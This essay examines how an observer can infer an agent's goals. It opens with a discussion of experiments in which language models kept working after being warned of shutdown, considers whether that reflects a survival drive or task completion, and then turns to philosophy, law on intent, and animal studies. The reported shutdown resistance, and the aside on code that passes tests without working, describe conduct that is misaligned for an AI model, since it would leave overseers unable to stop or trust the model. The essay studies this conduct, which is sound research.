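In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some language models kept working when someone tried to switch them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Palisade's most comprehensive experiment. Thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

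Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported the finding under a headline about a possible "survival drive". That interpretation makes staying switched on the models' goal, but they also needed to stay on to finish the maths problems. Either reason could lead a model to resist in nearly every run, so an observer can't tell which is right even from a resistance rate of 95%.

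Instructions made a large difference. When the user's prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction specified that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted a task, but in only 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, investigated the behaviour in a similar environment. They began with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the share of runs in which the model complied at once, out of 1,000 for each version.

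| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task without advance warning | 7% |
| User warns that shutdown may come and says to allow it | 84% |
| User says that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any other action as a failure to comply, including saving its work or looking around before it complied. The other 93% of runs were therefore not necessarily sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs for each model.

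The last row is the best evidence about the models' goal. A model whose only goal is to finish the problems has no reason to resist shutdown once they are done, while a model whose goal is to stay on has as much reason as before. If Gemini had even a 1% chance of resisting in each run, the chance of 1,000 compliant runs in a row would have been about 1 in 23,000.

This doesn't show that the models had no preference for staying on. A model that wanted to survive but cared more about following instructions would also have complied. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models could have a mild preference of this kind, and argue that the environment is too noisy to measure it.

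The models may not have believed that anyone was going to shut them down. In a third of the runs where Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. With a warning, it failed to comply less often, but it wrote this in 89% of the runs where it failed. In a comment on the post, one of the investigators compared the situation to an escape room, where players who are told that taking the key will end the game assume that this is part of the puzzle. If Gemini was trying to solve such a puzzle, its goal was neither to survive nor just to finish the maths.

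Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and it agreed that a drive to complete tasks explained much of the behaviour. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* also says the models resisted shutdown so that they could keep pursuing their goals. The two groups disagree more about how reliably clear instructions solve the problem. Palisade's clarified instructions did not eliminate resistance in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's instructions in their environment and found them less effective than their own.

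Palisade added, fairly, that there are so many possible prompts that a determined search will find one to remove almost any behaviour. The successful wording shows that resistance depended heavily on how the models understood their instructions, but it doesn't show how they would react to instructions written without shutdown in mind. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

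Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a later experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. When the model saw a person press a large red shutdown button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. The person pressed the button before the patrol was over, so the model could again have been trying to complete its task.

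One reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals predicts that a model will resist shutdown to finish a task, even if it has no wish to survive for its own sake. The reply was that if a model takes its goal from its instructions, users can also instruct it to put shutdown first, which might not work on a model with a lasting goal of its own. The reader has a good point about the danger of the behaviour, but the reply is right about the kind of goal behind it.

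Thorstad considers the experiment weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It used a single task in which nothing serious was at stake, and he notes that the resistance came largely from Grok 4. That is true when the models were told to allow shutdown, but without that instruction all three of the most capable models resisted in most runs.

### When behaviour is inconsistent

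If an agent does something different each time it faces the same situation, an observer may suspect that it isn't pursuing any single goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this kind of inconsistency in language models. Their study came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, and it divides a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

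*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from each other. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. Another model answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average answer is correct, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 1. Both models are always off by 3, but only the first always errs in the same direction.

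Hägele and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models made more coherent errors on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

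High incoherence is good evidence that a model is not steadily pursuing some *other* goal, because that would make its errors consistent. It is much weaker evidence that the model has no goal at all. An unsteady darts player who aims at the bullseye may land her darts all around it, which gives her no bias and an incoherence of 1 even though she has a goal. Hägele and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the models got larger, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their reliability in getting there.

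An agent may also have a good reason to be unpredictable. A poker player may bluff with a hand one night and fold the same hand the next, while trying to win both times. The measure requires a known correct answer, so an observer can learn little from it about open-ended or hidden goals, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge.

Another test is to give a model a goal and see whether it keeps pursuing it as its surroundings change. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used this test on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model saw a complete map of a maze and moved towards a marked square one step at a time. It chose the best move less often as the mazes got larger and had more walls. But rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We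 would expect both results from an agent that was trying to reach the square but found complex mazes harder. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The model also tended to move towards keys, even when they were useless. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

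Collecting keys was not necessarily a second goal. The prompt had explained what keys and doors were for, so the model may have wrongly believed that it would need the key. It may also have learned from text about games that keys are usually worth having.

Failure is also ambiguous, because a model that never reaches the square may have the goal but lack the ability to get there. For this reason, Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal representations of the maze. They describe an alternative from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 to measure how goal-directed a model is relative to its capabilities. By that standard, failing to reach the square counts against a model only if it is capable of solving the maze.

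## Surprise, satisfaction and stopping

After an act, an observer can watch how the agent reacts to the result. If the agent is surprised, it probably expected something else. If it is pleased, it probably welcomed what happened, and if it stops, the result was probably good enough. But an agent can react in all three ways to a result it wasn't aiming for. In Aristotle's example, a man digging a hole for a plant finds treasure. He will be surprised and delighted, and he may well stop digging.

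Surprise doesn't rule out a goal either. Duff describes a man who fires at a distant target and thinks he will probably miss. A hit would surprise him, but he is still trying to hit the target. But Duff thinks an unskilled darts player can only hope for a triple twenty, not intend one, because nothing about his throw would count as aiming at that slot instead of at the top of the board.

### The test of failure

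In one of Duff's examples, a teacher fails Pat's essay. He knows the grade will hurt her, and he wants it to, because she has annoyed him all term. But he insists he chose the grade only because the essay deserved it. Duff accepts that the teacher may be lying. Still, the teacher's claim could be true, so wanting and expecting an effect can't be enough to make it someone's goal.

According to Duff, the teacher acts in order to hurt Pat only if he gives the grade *because* he wants to hurt her and believes the grade will do so. This requires that he would not have given the grade without that desire and belief, and that he would have done something else if he had seen a much more efficient way to hurt her.

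Duff then offers the *test of failure*. Suppose an effect that the agent expected doesn't happen. If the agent would regard the act as a failure, he was acting to bring that effect about. If not, it was only a side effect. Suppose Pat shrugs off her grade. A teacher who only wanted to mark the essay fairly has still done so, but a teacher who failed her in order to hurt her has not done what he set out to do. (Courts have not always drawn the line between intending and foreseeing in the same place.)

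The legal writer A. K. W. Halpin objects that the test gives the wrong result about means. A man sends Pat a begging letter in which he pretends to be a poor widow. She sees through the lie but sends him money anyway. He got the money, so his act doesn't seem to have failed, and the test seems to imply that he never intended to deceive her. Duff replies that we must apply the test using the man's beliefs when he sent the letter. He thought he would get nothing unless he deceived her, so he intended the deception as a means.

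The reply works, but it makes the test harder to use. An observer who sees the man open Pat's envelope with delight learns nothing about whether he meant to deceive Pat. The observer has to know what he believed when he posted the letter.

The test also gives an unclear answer when an agent has two sufficient reasons. Duff imagines a man who returns a lost wallet for the reward but would have returned it anyway. Duff says this man intends to get the reward *or* to return the wallet to its owner, so he succeeds even if there is no reward. But Duff also says an act fails at least in part when an intended effect doesn't occur. By that standard, the man partly fails when there is no reward, if getting it was one of his aims.

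A more basic problem is that the test nearly restates the question. The teacher will regard his act as a failure if it didn't do what he meant it to do, so we can't apply the test without some idea of what he meant to do. The test is still useful to an observer because she can use it to know to look for a case where the expected effect doesn't happen.

### Failure without disappointment

An agent can be disappointed when an act succeeds or pleased when it fails, so disappointment, the obvious thing to look for in such a case, is not a sure sign of failure. If Pat shrugs off her grade, the teacher who marked her fairly has succeeded, but he is disappointed because he had hoped she would be hurt. The man with the begging letter is delighted, although he failed to deceive anyone.

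Duff gives another case that separates the two. A man is so desperate to leave London that he boards the first available plane, knowing that it is going to Manchester, which he dislikes. If it lands at Luton instead, he has still escaped from London, and he may be happier than if he had reached Manchester. If it lands at Manchester, an observer who sees him looking unhappy at the airport might wrongly conclude that his plan had failed.

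An act fails when it doesn't achieve the agent's goal, but the agent can be disappointed about anything they hoped for. Failure and disappointment usually go together because people mostly act to get things they want. So disappointment is reasonable evidence that an act failed, but it is weaker evidence when the agent had several hopes for the same event.

### Lettuce instead of banana

Some of the best-known evidence of disappointment in animals comes from an experiment that the psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh published in 1928. A macaque watched him hide a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then secretly replaced the banana with lettuce, which the monkey accepted when it had seen lettuce hidden. The monkey lifted the correct cup but left the lettuce, searched in and around the cup, and sometimes shrieked at the people in the room. *Too Good to Be True* (Knight, Klepac and Kralik,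 2013) reports that Tinklepaugh saw no clear reaction when he replaced lettuce with banana.

The monkey's refusal suggests that it expected something better than lettuce, but not necessarily banana. In a model like Lind's, the cup could simply have acquired a high value, and lettuce would be worth less than that. The search is better evidence that the monkey had a particular food in mind, though an animal might also search for anything better than lettuce.

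An experimenter can separate these explanations by swapping two foods that the animal likes equally. Kersken and colleagues did this with capuchin monkeys in 2020, dropping one food into a box and then revealing a different food of equal value. Smith, Lambert and Seed (2026) report in *Quantifying ‘surprise’ in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella)* that the monkeys explored the box more after a swap than when the food stayed the same. This suggests that they expected a particular food, not just food of a certain value.

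But when Smith and colleagues tested 19 capuchins at Edinburgh Zoo, including 15 from the earlier study, they found no sign of surprise. They dropped food into a small tower with a hidden shelf, then lifted the tower to reveal food on a bed of wood shavings. In half of the main trials, they dropped a good food and revealed a poor one, or the reverse. The monkeys dug in the shavings for about as long whether or not the food had changed. They took longer to eat the poor food, but seeing a better one dropped first made no difference. Too few monkeys called out or pushed the apparatus around for the researchers to compare their emotional reactions.

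Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. For most monkeys, the good food was raisins, which they got every day, and the poor food was maize, which was hard to see among the shavings. Each monkey also saw only two swaps. The monkeys may have expected a particular food without reacting in a way the experiment could detect, so a lack of visible surprise is weak evidence that an agent expected what it got.

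An animal may also react negatively to an outcome that it wants. Knight and colleagues showed two rhesus monkeys either a cereal pellet or a marshmallow for three seconds, then offered them a food that they could accept by pressing a button. The monkeys eventually accepted every offer, but they were slower when it differed from what they had seen. They reacted most strongly when the offer was better than expected, repeatedly turning their heads away before they took the food. Knight and colleagues think that the monkeys judged separately how well they had predicted the offer and how good it was. Two monkeys are too few to show how common this is, but an observer who saw them turn away and didn't see them take the food could easily have concluded that they didn't want marshmallows.

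Even when an animal is clearly dissatisfied, it may be hard to tell what it is comparing its reward with. In a well-known experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, capuchins often refused cucumber when another monkey received a grape for the same task. Brosnan and de Waal thought the monkeys objected to the unequal rewards. *Inequity aversion in dogs* describes another explanation, *successive negative contrast*, in which an animal responds less to a reward because it recently had a better one. Roma and colleagues found that capuchins were less willing to accept cucumber if they had previously had grapes themselves, but Brosnan and de Waal reanalysed their own data and reported that earlier grapes had made no difference.

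An agent can also expect something without having it as a goal. Dogs and rooks look longer at events that seem physically impossible, or explore them, even when they have nothing to gain. In Tinklepaugh's experiment, the best evidence that the monkey wanted banana is that it kept searching after it found lettuce. A monkey that just wanted food could have stopped there. To establish that the monkey went to the cup because it expected banana, an experimenter would have to change how much it wanted banana before it set out.

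### Faces before and after the news

An observer can often see a person's reaction while the outcome is still in doubt. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested how much this helps. They told online volunteers about Grace, who hears that a plane has crashed on a route her co-worker John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and she believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. The volunteers learned whether John had lived or died, saw a picture of Grace's face, and rated the four combinations of belief and desire.

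One group of 52 people saw only Grace's reaction to the outcome. They could tell what she wanted, but they identified her belief in only two of the eight versions of the story. Another 57 people also saw her face before she learned the outcome, and they rated the correct combination of belief and desire highest in all eight. If she went from happy to sad, or from sad to happy, they inferred that she had been wrong about which plane John was on.

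The first group made little use of surprise, although other volunteers could recognise it in the same faces. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may have taken surprise as a sign that Grace was especially happy or sad. Death may also shock even someone who expects it. Infants appear to use surprise in a simpler setting. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, infants aged 12 to 18 months looked longer at an improbable outcome than a probable one, but this difference shrank or reversed after another person had looked surprised.

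Wu and colleagues then tested a story in which Grace, visiting a chemical factory, puts an unlabelled white powder in John's coffee. In some versions she believes it is sugar, and in others she believes it is poison. The 49 volunteers saw her action and her reaction to the outcome, and could infer her belief and desire when these made the action sensible. When the action was not sensible in this way, they still identified her desire but got her belief wrong. In one version, Grace wanted John to live but believed the powder was poison, and she looked happy and surprised when he survived. The volunteers inferred that she had believed it was sugar, which explains why she put it in his coffee but not why she was surprised. People made the same kind of mistake even when they also saw her face before the outcome.

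The model that Wu and colleagues used to predict these judgements extends inverse planning:

P(b, d | a, o, r₀, r₁) ∝ P(r₁ | b, d, a, o) × P(r₀ | b, d, a) × P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

Here b and d are Grace's belief and desire, a is her action, o is the outcome, and r₀ and r₁ are her reactions before and after she learns the outcome. The third term on the right is the probability of the action given her belief and desire, as in Baker's maze model. The first two terms are the corresponding probabilities for her reactions. In the version where John survives the poison, someone who wants him to live and thinks the powder is poison would be so unlikely to put it in his coffee that the third term outweighs her surprise.

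The model's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the volunteers' judgements in every experiment. But Wu and colleagues took the probability of each expression, given a belief and desire, from other volunteers' ratings. The close fit therefore shows that people's inferences from faces are consistent with their ideas about what faces reveal, but not that those ideas are right. The experimenters had also put together Grace's expressions to match her belief and desire, and real people's expressions may match theirs less closely.

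A more recent model, in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023), uses inverse planning to infer what a player in a game wants and believes, then predicts how the player will evaluate the result. An observer could make such a prediction for each candidate goal and compare the predictions with the player's actual reaction.

### One outcome and four reactions

Suppose the household in Anscombe's example dies, and the observer sees how the man who pumped the water reacts to the news. The table lists the explanations each reaction favours.

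| | He is pleased | He is dismayed |
|---|---|---|
| He expected the deaths | He meant to poison the household, or he pumped for his pay and hated the chiefs | He pumped for his pay and was sorry for the household, or he meant to poison them but regretted having to |
| He did not expect the deaths | He knew nothing about the poison and hated the chiefs, or he tried to poison them but thought it wouldn't work | He knew nothing about the poison and wished them no harm, or he meant only to make them ill |

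His reaction narrows down what he expected and what he welcomed, but a poisoner or a man only doing his job could be in any of the four cells. The reaction helps less if many people would have it anyway. Suppose the observer knows that the man expected the deaths, and that 90% of poisoners would look pleased. If half of the men who pumped only for their pay would also look pleased, the likelihood ratio is 1.8. If only 5% of them would, it is 18. These chiefs were exterminating people, so plenty of men who had no part in killing them might be glad they were dead.

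The observer could learn more if the household survived. Both a poisoner and a paid worker who hated the chiefs would be disappointed, but only the poisoner's plan would have failed. He would have a reason to find out what went wrong with the poison and try again, while the worker could take his wages and go home. What the man does next isn't conclusive evidence, because a poisoner may be too frightened to try again and a worker may decide to kill the household himself.

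### Feigned and hidden reactions

A poisoner who expects the police to question him has a good reason to weep. If he can do it convincingly, he is about as likely to weep as an innocent man, so the observer learns little from his tears. A reaction is better evidence if the agent had no time to prepare it or didn't know that anyone was watching.

People also hide what they feel. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* points out that anger at one's boss may look very different from anger at a driver who cuts in. Smith and colleagues suggest that animals may hide pleasure too, staying quiet when they find unexpectedly good food so that others don't come and take it.

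Relief is easy to mistake for satisfaction. Duff describes a terrorist who plants a bomb to damage property and gives a warning in time for people to leave. If it explodes without killing anyone, she may be visibly relieved. Someone who sees only her face might think she is pleased with the damage. An observer who knows she is relieved because nobody died has evidence that she foresaw the danger and did not want anyone to die.

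Language models often write things like "Perfect!" when a step seems to work. They learn from human writing, where such phrases tend to follow success, so a model can write them after a success whether or not it was working towards that result. Training may also have encouraged a cheerful tone. If a coding model writes "Perfect!" both when a program works and when it merely passes its tests, the word doesn't help an observer tell which was the goal. The word would be better evidence if it predicted what the model did next, such as whether it kept looking for bugs.

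### When the agent stops

Suppose a woman goes through her kitchen drawers and stops when she picks up a corkscrew. If she was looking for a corkscrew, the probability that she stops there might be 0.95. If she was looking for candles, she would stop at that moment only if she gave up or was interrupted, so the probability might be 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 19. But if the doorbell rings as she picks up the corkscrew, she would probably stop in either case, and the ratio is close to 1.

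An agent that stops without being interrupted may still have settled for less than it wanted. Someone who looks at nine flats and takes the ninth may have wanted a garden and accepted a balcony. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, which means choosing the first option that is good enough. What counts as good enough depends partly on how hard it is to keep looking, so a tired flat-hunter may accept a flat she would have turned down a week earlier.

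An observer who suspects that an agent stopped because it was tired or short of time can wait to see whether it starts again. In 1928 the psychologist Maria Ovsiankina reported that people she interrupted during small tasks usually resumed them when they could, though she offered no reward for finishing. If the woman wanted candles, she will probably return to the drawers after answering the door. If she doesn't, she may have been looking for the corkscrew instead, or the visitor may have brought candles.

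With an AI agent, the observer should first check what ended the run. Many agents can take only a limited number of steps, and one that reaches the limit would have stopped there whatever its goal was. An agent that stops earlier may have achieved a good enough result, but it may also have given up or returned to the user with a question.

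## Two intentions in one act, and ends the agent did not foresee

The woman searching her kitchen drawers may have wanted both a corkscrew and candles. In the cases so far, evidence for one goal mostly counted against the others. But one act can serve two goals, and almost every act has results that the agent knows about but doesn't aim at. The observer then has to work out what part each result played in the decision to act.

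### Two results, four explanations

Suppose an act has two results, worth v₁ and v₂ to the agent, and requires effort c. If the values add up, the agent acts when v₁ + v₂ is greater than c.

A man may travel to a wedding both to see an old friend and to please his mother, when he would have gone for either reason alone, so v₁ and v₂ are each greater than c. A woman may take a train to Leeds to visit a museum and have lunch with her cousin, when neither alone would have been worth the fare. Each value is then smaller than c, but their sum is greater. A commuter may cycle to work because it is the quickest way, and be glad that it keeps her fit, though she would not cycle for fitness alone.

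If v₂ is negative, the agent acts in spite of the second result. In *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, Roughley gives the example of Gill, who drinks a lot of gin to get drunk and knows that she risks an awful hangover. He says Gill *accepts* the hangover without aiming at it, because she chooses the evening and the risk of a hangover together.

The table shows what each of them would do if the two results came apart.

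| | Only result 1 available | Only result 2 available | Easy way to prevent result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals, each enough (wedding) | Acts | Acts | Ignores it |
| Two goals, enough only together (Leeds) | Doesn't act | Doesn't act | Ignores it |
| Goal with a welcome bonus (cycling) | Acts | Doesn't act | Ignores it |
| Goal with an unwanted effect (gin) | Acts | Doesn't act | Takes it |

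The cyclist and Gill differ only in the last column. Gill would take a pill that prevented hangovers, but the cyclist wouldn't take one that stopped her getting fit.

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child who would never notice being cheated. Fair prices are also good for business, so Kant thought we had no grounds to believe the man acted from duty. He might care enough about both honesty and profit that either alone would keep his prices fair. Or he might charge fair prices only for the profit, though he also enjoys thinking of himself as honest.

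An observer can learn more by watching the shopkeeper serve a tourist who will never come back. If he charges the tourist a fair price, honesty alone is probably enough to motivate him. To find out whether profit alone is also enough, the observer needs a case where a fixed price is profitable but dishonest, such as a secret deal with the shop across the road to keep prices high.

Even then, the observer learns only which goals are strong enough to make the shopkeeper act. He may act on only one of them on a given day, like Davidson's Larry, who had two reasons to visit the barber. The model also has no clear boundary between a bonus and a minor second goal, because even a small v₂ adds something to the case for acting. This rarely matters for predicting what the shopkeeper will do, but it might matter for deciding whether he deserves praise.

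### The two bombers

Bratman's two bombers both want to help win a war by weakening the enemy, and both will drop bombs that kill the children in a school. Terror Bomber attacks the school to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant next to it. He knows the children will die and has worried about it a lot, but he has decided that destroying the plant matters more. Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber only expects them as a side effect. Bratman still allows that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally.

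Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, sets out Bratman's three marks of intending an effect:

- *Planning.* Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by choosing the time of day and the type of bomb.
- *Ruling out options.* He can't also order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children.
- *Adjusting the act.* If he learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will take his bombs there.

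Strategic Bomber does none of this. If the children leave, he still bombs the plant.

An observer can look for these signs before anyone moves the children. Suppose the school is open for 6 hours in every 24 and the plant is an equally good target at any time. Terror Bomber is almost certain to attack during school hours. A Strategic Bomber who gave the children no thought would attack then a quarter of the time, so a raid in school hours favours Terror Bomber by a likelihood ratio of about 4. The ratio is much higher if Strategic Bomber regrets the deaths, because he would probably attack at night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* entry says it is reasonable to assume that people who regret causing harm will try to avoid or reduce it.

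A bomber who attacks the plant but also hates the enemy's children complicates this. He would welcome their deaths, so if all hours suit the raid equally well, he may choose one when the school is full. He then chooses the hour in order to kill the children, but that isn't why he is making the raid, since he would bomb the plant even if the children left.

The direction of an adjustment matters too, because a careful Strategic Bomber might also track where the children are, so that he could strike while they were out. *The Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that Terror Bomber may have misgivings about the killings, so feelings are a poor guide to intention.

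Di Nucci argues that the example leaves important questions open. Bratman says that Strategic Bomber might have attacked the school if that had been his only option. We also don't know what the pilots believe. If each thinks that only his own method would weaken the enemy, each might have done what the other did had they swapped beliefs. If both think that either method would work, we need to know why Terror Bomber aims at the children.

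Di Nucci is criticising the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The gaps in what we are told about the pilots' beliefs and options matter less for inferring an intention. Di Nucci agrees that Bratman's marks distinguish the pilots however we fill in those gaps. This holds even if the munitions are *under* the school, since only Strategic Bomber then has to choose bombs that penetrate deep into the ground. But the marks identify only what each pilot intends on this raid. To predict the next raid, an observer also needs to know what the pilot believes and what else he could attack.

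### The problem of closeness

Jonathan Bennett argued that even Terror Bomber doesn't need the children to die, because it would be enough if everyone believed until the war ended that they were dead. Terror Bomber could therefore claim that he intends only to make them seem dead, and merely foresees that they will die.

Philippa Foot had raised the same difficulty with a case in which a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a group of explorers who have dynamite. *Quinn on Double Effect*, by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, quotes her as saying that it would be ridiculous for the explorers to claim that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a magnate hires someone to enter a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The killer argues that he intended to kill a mammal,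 not a human being.

These are cases of the *problem of closeness*. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) explains that intentions seem so fine-grained that in nearly every situation an agent need not intend harm. The obvious remedy is to count an effect as intended if it is close enough to what the agent aims at, but it is very hard to say how close it must be.

A causal link between an act and an effect is too weak a test of whether the agent intends the effect. Roughley discusses a doctor who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb and another who crushes a foetus's skull to save the mother. If the second doctor intends the foetus's death just because crushing its skull will cause it, then the first must intend it too, since removing the womb also causes death. Requiring a logical link would be too strict, because crushing a skull doesn't *entail* killing.

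Some philosophers accept that intentions are as narrow as the explorers claim. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes followers of Thomas Aquinas who think someone could fire a flame-thrower at an attacker intending only to stop him, while knowing it would kill him. This view is consistent, but it makes the absence of an intention to kill much less reassuring.

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and whether they come to harm partly because of that involvement. The explorers use the fat man's body in this way and Terror Bomber uses the children, but Strategic Bomber does not use them. Quinn's test doesn't require anyone to separate death from being blown to pieces. It does count some acts that many people approve of, such as a soldier throwing himself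 on a grenade to shield others, because he deliberately involves himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes this as a difficulty for using Quinn's distinction to explain why such acts are permissible.

Bratman's marks give a good answer to Bennett. Terror Bomber can make the children seem dead only by killing them, so he has to plan their deaths and follow them if they move. That is enough to say that he intends to kill them, even if he would have been content with a convincing fake. The marks don't settle Foot's case in the same way. The explorers have to plan how to blow the man up, but they wouldn't check whether he was dead afterwards, and they might be delighted if he somehow survived. They clearly intend to blow him up, and saying that they don't intend his death shouldn't make that sound any better.

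### Foresight in English law

Courts have to decide how to treat defendants who foresaw a death that was neither their goal nor their means. Pearl Hyam, whose case reached the House of Lords in 1974, set fire to a house by pouring petrol through the letterbox, and two children died. She wanted to frighten their mother, Mrs Booth, into leaving town, which would separate her from a Mr Jones. As Duff explains, Lord Diplock saw no difference, for crimes of this kind, between wanting a result and knowing that it is likely. Lord Hailsham objected that a surgeon would then intend to kill her patient whenever she knew that an operation would probably kill him. Duff's own explanation is that the surgeon operates only to prevent the patient's death, so her act fails if he dies.

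In *Moloney* (1985), a man had shot his stepfather during a drunken contest to see who could load a shotgun faster. The House of Lords decided that foresight of a probable death is evidence of an intention to kill, but is not itself that intention. But Duff shows that Lord Bridge gave conflicting answers about a result that the defendant thinks is *certain*. He sometimes treated foresight of such a result as evidence from which a jury might infer intention. Elsewhere he seemed to treat it as intention, as when he said that a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester intends to go there, because his arrival is morally certain.

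The current rule comes from *Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The trial judge told the jury that it could find the necessary intention if the father had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this was too broad and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. If killing or seriously injuring the victim was not the defendant's purpose, a jury may find that he intended it only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from what he did and that he realised this.

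Lawyers still disagree whether such foresight is intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn said in *Woollin* that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. But under his direction, jurors who find such foresight are "entitled to find" intention, which suggests that they may decline to. In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the defendants had thrown a young man into a river, and he couldn't swim. The Court of Appeal treated the rule as one of evidence, though it thought there was little difference between the two views.

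If we treat foresight purely as evidence, it is evidence of a purpose only when nothing else explains the act. If Moloney knew that his gun was pointing at his stepfather from six feet away, it is hard to see why he would fire except to shoot him. But suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on its cargo, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone on board. He would do the same whether or not he also wanted the passengers dead, so his foresight has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A jury looking only for his purpose should conclude that he did not intend to kill them.

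*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) argues that the law needs a category of *oblique intent* that covers some side effects. Without it, anyone accused of a crime could say that the criminal outcome was only a side effect of something else. The category also needs limits, so that not every side effect creates liability. The paper proposes a formal definition for AI systems in which a side effect counts as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a threshold, whatever value the system places on it.

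A simple probability threshold for oblique intent can miss a man who plants a bomb on a plane. If the bomb works only one time in ten, the passengers' deaths are far from certain when he plants it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) deals with this by also counting side effects of the *outcome* he intends. The passengers will die if the plane explodes as he plans, so he obliquely intends to kill them even if the bomb is unreliable.

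The best argument for leaving the jury some freedom comes from cases where the defendant had a very good reason to act. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins in order to save one of them, knowing that the operation would kill the other. Two of the three judges thought the surgeons would intend the second twin's death under *Woollin*, and relied on necessity to make the operation lawful. The third thought they would not. A jury free to decline to find intention could acquit the surgeons without any special defence. But it seems better to acquit them openly on the ground of necessity than to ask a jury to express its approval as a finding about their state of mind.

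Some offences require a narrower intention. During the Second World War, a man called Steane broadcast for the Germans after they threatened his family. He knew that this would help the enemy, but the court held that a jury need not conclude that he acted "with intent" to do so. Duff thinks there is a good case for this difference. People can be fully responsible for side effects they bring about intentionally, but some crimes consist partly in what the agent was trying to achieve.

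### How moral judgement changes the answer

Jurors may apply even a clear definition of intent inconsistently. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) notes that common-law countries have often left intent undefined and relied on a concept that jurors already share. There is good evidence that people apply this concept differently depending on whether they approve of what happened.

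In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave a short story to 78 people in a public park in Manhattan. In the story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Half of the participants read a version with "help" in place of "harm" throughout.

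In one experiment, people read about a chairman who wanted profit from a programme, expected it to affect the environment as a side effect and didn't care about that effect. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally, although his stated attitude was the same in both stories. In a second experiment, about a lieutenant who moves his men as a side effect of taking a hill, the figures were 77% when he sent them into the line of fire and 30% when he sent them out of it.

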